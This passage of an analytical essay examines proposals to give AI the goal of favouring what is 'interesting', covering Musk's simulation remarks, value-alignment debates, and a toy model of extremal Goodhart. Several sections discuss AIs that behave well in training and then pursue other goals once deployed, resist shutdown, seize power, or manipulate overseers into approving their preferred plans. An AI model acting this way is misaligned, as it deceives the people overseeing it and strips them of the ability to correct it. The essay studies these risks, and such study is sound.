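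In the *Tablet* interview, Musk also said he wanted to "imbue AI with" American values such as freedom of action and freedom of thought, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). According to the summary in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he suggested that an AI's goal could be to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole.

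A goal that mentions humanity is an improvement because it doesn't depend on whether the AI finds us interesting. But Musk also said that these values are not shared worldwide, so he has returned to the question he hoped to avoid in 2023 and answered it with the values he likes. "Freedom" is also a value-laden word, so it raises the general dilemma about similar and dissimilar minds.

### Ending boring simulations

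Musk makes another claim about interest, in which someone else is simulating humanity. In Outlook Business' *Elon Musk on Kamath’s WTF Podcast*, he notes that video games went from *Pong* to nearly photographic worlds in a few decades. If this continues, he expects a civilisation like ours to create millions or billions of realistic simulated universes. He argues that their creators would discard the less interesting ones, so we are probably "a distillation of what's interesting".

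Musk told Patel and Collison that the most interesting outcome is the most likely, and that whoever is running our simulation will keep paying the computing bill as long as we stay interesting. He drew practical advice from this in the interview with Isaacson, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes him as saying that "the most important thing is just don't be boring". He put the probability that we live in a simulation at 50 per cent, after a physicist at dinner told him it was 0 and a computer scientist told him it was 100 per cent.

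Suppose that we do live in one, and that its makers dislike boredom. A simple calculation shows how much follows. Imagine 1,000 simulated worlds that each have an even chance of taking an interesting turn or a boring one. About 500 take each. The simulators then shut down 80 per cent of the boring worlds, which leaves 100 of them. Among the surviving worlds, the share that took the interesting turn is

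500 / (500 + 100) ≈ 83 per cent

People in those worlds who look back will mostly find that events took the interesting turn. But before the turn, the chance of a boring one was still 50 per cent in every world, because shutting down boring worlds afterwards only makes a world more likely to end once it has taken a boring turn. Musk partly admits this, since he told Patel that the alternative to the interesting outcome is annihilation.

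He would have better grounds for a forecast if being interesting were a lasting trait that some worlds had from the start. A world that had survived many rounds of shutdowns would then probably have the trait and keep it. Even then, we should expect the future to be only about as interesting as the past, which is a much weaker prediction than expecting the *most* interesting outcome.

As further evidence, Musk said that the simulators seem to like irony. He pointed to the names of AI companies: OpenAI is closed, Stability AI is unstable, and Midjourney is not "mid" (slang for mediocre). He called Anthropic "misanthropic". Anyone can find a few ironic names by ignoring the rest. Musk also told Isaacson that everyone he had met at Anthropic was nice and conscientious, which weakens his fourth example.

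### Guessing what the simulators like

The argument also requires some idea of what the simulators find interesting. Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Yudkowsky's account of boredom, considered this problem in his 2001 essay *How to Live in a Simulation*. He advised people who might be simulated to live more for today, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy and interested in them. They would also have less reason to save for retirement, since the simulation might end first.

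Hanson's advice sounds like Musk's, but Hanson gives a reason for his guess about the simulators' tastes. He considers simulators who are our descendants and might have inherited some of our liking for a good story. He also allows that tastes in entertainment vary across times and cultures, and that our descendants' tastes will probably differ from ours. He therefore recommends what nearly all human audiences enjoy, such as comedy, heroism, sex and violence. His conclusions hold only other things being equal, and they concern how a person should behave, whereas Musk turns a similar thought into a prediction about the whole world.

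Musk's comparison with video games suggests that he has human-like simulators in mind too. But he also thinks there may be many layers of simulation, with each set of simulators living inside somebody else's simulation. The ones who decide whether to keep ours running might be very distant from us. If they were like Yudkowsky's pixel aliens, they might never get bored with anything we did.

We could try to infer the simulators' taste from the fact that they have kept our world running. Its history is nearly fourteen billion years of gas, rock and empty space, with human beings appearing only very briefly, so the simulators may well find a lifeless planet like Mars more interesting than us. Musk could reply that they started the program recently and filled in the earlier history, but nobody inside the simulation can check.

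If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it might not be looking for interest. Musk says that we stop our own simulations when they become boring, and this is often true of games. But an engineer who simulates a rocket flight hopes for a boring result, and if the rocket explodes, she may stop the program to find out why. A weather simulation runs to the last day of the forecast even if the weather is dull. In an experiment, the uneventful control run is as necessary as the others.

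An outcome that pleased the simulators might be terrible for us. Hanson lists violence among the things that audiences enjoy, so a person who took "don't be boring" seriously might conclude that we should start a war.

Mowshowitz's reason for ignoring the simulators when making decisions is that most of the value of our choices lies in worlds that nobody is simulating, and that versions of us in different worlds will tend to choose alike. Suppose one real Musk and a thousand simulated ones are deciding whether to release a dangerous AI, and will all make the same choice. An exciting disaster might keep the simulated worlds running a little longer, but it could destroy the real world's entire future. Someone who thought that simulated lives mattered as much as real ones might weigh this differently, because there would be a thousand times as many of them. But even that person would need to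 know what the simulators enjoy before expecting a disaster to help.

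## The dilemma for goals that use the word, and ways to fix its reference

Simulators who enjoyed violence would be dangerous to us, and simulators with alien tastes might have no use for us. A designer who tells an AI to favour whatever is interesting, and lets it apply the word by its own values, faces a dilemma between these two risks.

1. The AI's values either resemble human values or they don't.
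2. If they do, "interesting" will pick out roughly what we mean by it. But an AI with values like ours would already have reasons to protect people, so the resemblance does the work and the word adds little. The AI will also share the human taste for wars and disasters.
3. If they don't, "interesting" will pick out something else, and pursuing it will protect nothing we care about, except by luck.
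4. So the word itself protects nobody.

This is a reconstruction from arguments that several people have made separately. The nearest early version is probably Scott Alexander's 2023 essay on xAI in Astral Codex Ten. In that essay, an AI may find humans interesting and still make them suffer, or it may be curious about something other than what we care about. Alexander supposes that the most complex and unpredictable part of a human is how fingerprints form, while our food culture is a dull product of a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and leave us able to eat only sludge. *If Anyone Builds It* connects the two possibilities more closely, arguing that an AI would probably find something other than humans most fascinating, and that the outcome would likely be horrible if it did choose something like humans.

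### Inheriting human taste

*God Mode Is Boring* compares two imagined worlds. In the Pod, a hundred thousand monks enjoy the highest form of meditative bliss and nothing ever happens. Galactic Westeros, named after the setting of *Game of Thrones*, has trillions of people, great houses competing for power, beautiful art, slaves and a lot of misery. The post claims that most people would rather Galactic Westeros existed than the Pod, though they might not choose to live there. It offers no survey evidence, but many people who enjoy war novels will recognise the preference.

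An AI that shared only this preference would be dangerous. Most people who enjoy war novels don't start wars, because they also care about the people who would die, and an AI with the full set of human values would have the same restraint. So the danger in the second step comes from making one human value the whole goal, as "Favour whatever is interesting" does with curiosity.

The word "interesting" could still be of some use in a goal given to an AI that shared all our values. If two futures were equally good for everyone in them, the AI would choose the more interesting one, but its other values would already have made both safe.

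An AI could also share our taste in things without wanting us around. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a hypothetical AI drawn to the kinds of truths that humans tend to express. It would have better ways to get more of them than keeping humans around for conversation, and the people alive today wouldn't be the most efficient source. *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that after horses stopped being economically useful, some survived because some people like having them around, and an AI would need to feel the same about us.

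### Values that partly overlap

The dilemma assumes that the AI uses its own values to judge what is interesting, but it doesn't have to. Quill could learn to compute Mara::interesting while preferring paperclips, and an AI with alien values might likewise use a human standard because someone had told it to. Or, if some things merit interest no matter who is judging, an alien mind might discover what they are, as it could discover what water is made of. It would still need a reason to act on the discovery.

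The dilemma also treats resemblance as all or nothing. In a simple model of the cases in between, an AI has a million options, each with one score for how interesting it is by human standards and another by the AI's. Both sets of scores are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them measures how closely they go together, and would be 1 if they always matched. The AI chooses the option that scores highest by its own standards.

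On average, the highest of a million such scores is about 4.86. The expected human score of the chosen option is this figure multiplied by the correlation:

0.9 × 4.86 ≈ 4.38

0.3 × 4.86 ≈ 1.46

With a correlation of 0.9, the AI does nearly as well as a human chooser would. Its choice has an expected human score of 4.38, and only about six of the million options score higher. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected human score is 1.46, which is still better than average, but more than 70,000 options score higher.

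These results depend on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Rescaling the AI's scores doesn't change its favourite, so we can write its score for an option as the human score plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.9 requires them to have a standard deviation of about 0.48. Suppose the errors have that same standard deviation, and so the same correlation, but follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, in which most errors are small and a few are enormous. Among a million options, the largest error will typically be about 30, while the highest human score is still only about 5. The AI will almost always choose the option with the largest error, whatever people think of it, and the expected human score falls to about 0.12.

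The last column of the table supposes that only the 100 options with the highest human scores would be good enough for us.

| Relation between the two scores | Expected human score | Chance of a good enough choice |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.86 | 100% |
| Correlation 0.9, normal errors | 4.38 | 91% |
| Correlation 0.3, normal errors | 1.46 | 1% |
| Correlation 0.9, heavy-tailed errors | 0.12 | 0.02% |

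With only ten options, an AI with a correlation of 0.9 would choose one with an expected human score of about 1.4 under either kind of error, compared with a best possible 1.54. So someone who tested the AI on short lists could easily miss the difference between the two kinds of error. The difference would become disastrous only when the AI had far more options.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of argument "extremal Goodhart" in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Two sets of values may agree over a limited range of options, but an extreme search goes far beyond that range, where the agreement may break down. Carlsmith adds that people who use the argument need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. In the model, it doesn't break down if the errors are normally distributed. Nobody knows which kind of error a powerful AI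 would make about human interests, but Yudkowsky's puzzle device suggests that enormous errors are possible, since it scores nearly the maximum on Schmidhuber's formula yet bores people.

### The debate over near misses

The LessWrong post *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* asks what rules out this middle ground, in which an AI gets some human values wrong but keeps enough of the others for its future to be somewhat interesting. Someone had asked Yudkowsky whether, if all humans were dead, a runaway AI would still be the boring kind that makes paperclips, or might produce something we would find amusing or cool. He replied, "Yep and nope respectively."

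Its answer relies on an argument by Alexander about evolution. Natural selection favours animals that spread their genes, but it couldn't make that their goal, because a reptile has no idea what a gene is. It gave them simpler drives, such as the one for sex, that had much the same result. AI training is also a blind search and may settle on the first goal that leads to good enough behaviour. If the search favours simple goals, it is very unlikely to stop at one nearly as complicated as the whole of human values.

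One commenter objected that actual training methods don't favour simplicity alone. An AI's early goals might also influence what it learns later, so it could end up with many different values. Another commenter compared the AI to a Mars rover. Engineers aim a rover at Mars, so a small mistake can make it narrowly miss. The post's author answered that a deceptive AI could seem to be heading for Mars throughout training and then pursue an unrelated goal once deployed. The second commenter called that a crash on the launchpad, and thought it reasonably likely that people would have some technique for preventing it.

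Evolution may have come closer than the argument suggests, since many people say they want children for their own sake. The commenter who pointed this out also cited the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano to support the view that an unaligned AI could well keep some elements of human value.

The two sides may also be setting different standards for "interesting". One commenter found warp drives and Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect a star's light) cool in themselves, but didn't assign much value to a future that contained them. The post's author used the word in a stronger sense, to mean "valuable by our lights in some respect, even if only slightly". By that definition, a happy civilisation of AIs would be better than a universe of paperclips.

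Like Yudkowsky, Soares would welcome strange minds having their own kinds of fun, but regards that attitude as a human value. He calls such values cosmopolitan because they include a wish for other minds to get what they want. He doesn't expect an AI to acquire these values just because they are generous.

Cosmopolitan values make more options acceptable. Suppose a cosmopolitan would accept the best 10,000 of the million options instead of only the best 100. An AI with a correlation of 0.3 and normal errors would then have an 18 per cent chance of making an acceptable choice, instead of 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.9 and heavy-tailed errors, its chance would still be only about 1.4 per cent.

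A future that is good by cosmopolitan standards might not include us. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander imagines AIs that are conscious individuals and care about art and philosophy, and admits he would still have some objection. He compares them to an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The people on Earth would take little comfort in learning that the aliens had excellent taste in music.

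Carlsmith worries that the argument about small differences would also apply to most human beings. Some of his friends would accept a future that repeated the best experiences forever, or one in which people lived in pleasant simulations. Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy nearly all value, so by his standard these friends are effectively paperclip maximisers. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than paperclips if they controlled the future. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable, and studying the differences between people might help show which. He also repeats Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small difference. For instance, what happens when boredom is removed altogether doesn't necessarily show what would happen if an AI got bored slightly sooner than we do.

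### How human-like an AI's motives must be

Carlsmith returned to the subject in late 2025, in the eighth essay of another series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their book that present training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that will lead to disaster. He finds the strange drives plausible but doesn't think disaster has to follow.

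Yudkowsky calls an AI a sovereign if we could safely let it control the whole future without accepting correction. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right, so he doesn't want anyone to build one with present methods. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI must not lie to gain power, resist being shut down, or take over the world, but it needn't want the same distant future as we do.

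He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts may diverge in some cases, but this doesn't mean that the second AI will tell a catastrophic lie. Two people can disagree about what honesty requires in bizarre situations, and we may still trust both of them in a situation that is merely unusual.

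How much error we can tolerate in an AI's concept depends on what the AI does with it. An image classifier can recognise most photographs of cats even if its concept of a cat is slightly off. If you used it to search for the most cat-like image possible, the errors would matter much more, because the search would pick whatever scored highest. Similarly, an AI with a slightly strange concept of "interesting" might do well at removing dull exhibits from a museum, but fill the building with puzzle devices if it had to design the most interesting exhibit possible.

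An AI that refuses certain actions can still be dangerous if it also works hard towards a distant goal. Carlsmith discusses the worry that it will find a harmful plan its prohibitions don't cover. For example, an AI that won't lie might look for a way to take control without lying. If the AI treats each prohibition as only one consideration among others, a large enough gain may also outweigh the prohibition. He hopes people can also limit the harmful options available to AIs, especially those not yet powerful enough to take over easily. Even so, he thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives.

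In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says he now gives less weight to the old argument about losing a single value such as boredom, because present methods are too crude to get all the others right. He expects AIs to get parts of human value roughly right in training, then to prefer options outside training that are very different from what people had hoped for. The heavy-tailed errors in the model have this effect.

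### Naming the judges

A designer could remove the AI's own taste from the goal by specifying whose taste to use. For example, she could tell the AI to favour whatever a particular panel of a thousand people would find interesting. The panel's responses would then fix the reference of "interesting", and an alien mind could use the word correctly if it predicted those responses well.

If "interesting" means whatever the panel finds interesting when the AI acts, the AI could succeed by drugging the panel to find gravel fascinating. The designer can block this by specifying the panel's current tastes, much as Oscar's word "water" refers to the liquid on Earth even when he visits another planet. But then the AI will keep using those tastes after the panel's and everyone else's have changed. Alexander has a similar concern about AIs trained to share our exact current values, which he thinks might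 permanently rule out moral progress. He sees that risk even for people who like the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023.

The members of any panel will disagree. Averaging their scores could favour things that everybody finds mildly interesting, while taking each person's highest score could favour something that only one person finds fascinating. Choosing between these methods is another value judgement that the word "interesting" doesn't settle. The panel may also have no useful opinion about things that none of its members can understand.

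### Idealised judges

Some proposals rely on what improved versions of people would think or want, rather than what actual people do. In the best known, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would roughly work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, then act where those wishes agree. Alexander suggests an AI that follows what Dostoevsky, Martin Luther King, Mother Teresa and the philosopher Peter Singer would jointly think if they were superintelligent, unbiased and knew all the facts. Where they disagreed, it would choose the view that gave people the most freedom. He adds that nobody should start with such a plan, because we would get it wrong.

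On these proposals, the judgements of imaginary people fix the reference. This allows for moral progress and lets the AI correct mistakes that come from ignorance. But more knowledge creates a problem for "interesting". If Mara knew every fact, no proof could upset anything she took for granted, so by Davis's account nothing would interest her. An AI that used this improved Mara's reactions might conclude that the whole universe was dull. It would have to use her recommendations for the actual Mara instead, who still has things to learn. A parent who knows the ending of a detective story can similarly judge that a child would enjoy it.

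Improved people might not agree either. Carlsmith calls the idea that human values will reliably converge on reflection a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He quotes Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. The lines share a stretch of track, where it doesn't matter which train you catch, and then run to opposite sides of the map. For example, utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible agree about many everyday cases with those who want only to prevent suffering, but if each group could arrange the whole universe, the first would fill it with happiness and the second might prefer it empty.

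An idealised verdict is also hard to check. If the AI said that our wiser selves would find a galaxy of tide registers enthralling, we couldn't ask those selves whether it was right.

### Learning the word from people, and caring about it

Designers can also let the AI learn what "interesting" means from what people write and choose, as OMNI's language model did. Human usage then fixes the reference, at least if the AI has learned the intended pattern, but many patterns can fit the same examples and differ elsewhere. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* raises the further possibility that an AI's internal states have contents unlike those of human thought. An AI might therefore say "interesting" whenever a person would, while its choices depend on something we have no word for.

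Even a perfect understanding of the word wouldn't supply a motive to pursue what it refers to. A market researcher may know exactly which toys delight three-year-olds without ever wanting to play with those toys herself. Becoming a better researcher wouldn't make her want to, because knowing what children like is different from liking it herself.

Yudkowsky explains why he expects AIs to acquire accurate beliefs more readily than the right motives. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which expose the mistake. But an AI can predict everything correctly and still want almost anything. If it understands people well but prefers paperclips, that preference won't make its predictions any worse.

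One could reply that training can correct choices as well as predictions. A developer can penalise an AI for proposing a war as easily as for getting a sum wrong. Such penalties can influence the AI's motives, but they apply only to the cases that training covers, and even there the AI might behave well for the wrong reason.

Carlsmith also replies that developers first train language models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty before they acquire anything like their final motives. Developers can therefore try to build motives out of concepts the models already have, whereas evolution couldn't give our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because none of them had the concept. Fairly simple training, he adds, has also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He argues that if people count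 bad behaviour as evidence that shaping models' motives will be difficult, they should count good behaviour as evidence that it may be easier.

This is a change from the debates of around 2010, when, as Alexander recalls, people hoped that a programmer might write the AI's long-term goal in a text file. A designer no longer has to define human interest in code before an AI can recognise it. Because the AI learns the concept early, it is also somewhat more likely to come to care about it. But the designer still has to make the AI care about it, and then find out whether she has succeeded. Carlsmith's evidence came from the models of 2025 and earlier, and he was very worried about AIs that behave well only to mislead their developers.

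### Keeping people as judges

People could keep making the decisions instead of fixing the meaning of "interesting" in advance. The AI would propose something, people would say whether it was what they wanted, and the word's reference would depend on these continuing judgements. Alexander points out the advantage of being able to intervene. If Musk builds an AI that follows his orders, he can order it to be curious and shout "Stop!" when it starts cutting people open, whereas he can't take the goal back if he builds an AI whose own goal is curiosity.

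The model with a million options shows how much this could help. Suppose the AI's errors are heavy-tailed. Instead of acting on its top option, it shows people its top 100, and they choose the one with the highest human score. The expected human score then rises from 0.12 to about 3.2. People only have to examine 100 options rather than a million, because even a fairly poor list of that length will usually contain some good ones.

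This assumes that people can see what each option would really be like. An AI could describe a terrible option attractively, or gradually change what people enjoy until they approved of the options it preferred. If the AI wanted a particular outcome badly enough, it might stop asking, so it needs a dependable motive to accept "no".

People might also give an obedient AI bad instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to obey. If ants could give us orders, they might ask for more crumbs, but they could not ask for anything that only we could imagine. People judging plans for a thousand star systems might be in much the same position.

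### Adding welfare and consent

Finally, a designer could ask for an interesting future that is also good for the people in it and has their consent. *God Mode Is Boring* gives two reasons for these additions. In Galactic Westeros, some people enjoy the drama while others suffer for it. The post also calls interestingness a luxury good, because a person in a torture chamber doesn't care how creative the torturer is and only wants to get out.

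A welfare condition alone might rule out too much, since people run ultramarathons and climb dangerous mountains, and the post argues that some suffering gives a life depth. Consent distinguishes the climber from someone an AI has stranded on a mountain to see what happens.

The AI's choice depends on how it combines these aims. The post also considers Pala, the small island society of Aldous Huxley's last novel, where people are healthy, make art and go rock climbing. Suppose Pala gets 8 for welfare and 8 for interest, the Pod 10 and 0, and Galactic Westeros 1 and 10. An AI that added the scores would choose Pala, with a total of 16. But if interest had no upper limit, a powerful AI might find a future that scored −50 for welfare and 1,000 for interest, and would prefer that. It would be safer to set minimum standards of welfare and consent for everyone, reject any future that failed them,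 and use interest only to choose among the rest.

"Welfare" and "consent" are value-laden words too, and each needs something to fix its reference. An AI that measured welfare by smiles could satisfy the minimum standard with drugs. It might get consent by manipulating people or by creating people who would agree to anything. A strict consent rule would forbid the AI to bring about any new people, because nobody can consent to being born, an objection the post takes from the Indian guru Osho. A looser rule might let people leave any situation they disliked, so the unwilling inhabitants of Galactic Westeros could at least leave.

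If the minimum standards worked, the instruction to favour what is interesting could help by giving the AI a reason to prefer Pala to the Pod, which a rule about welfare alone would not do. But people's safety would depend on the rules about welfare and consent, and the AI would have to care about those rules even when breaking them would be more interesting.
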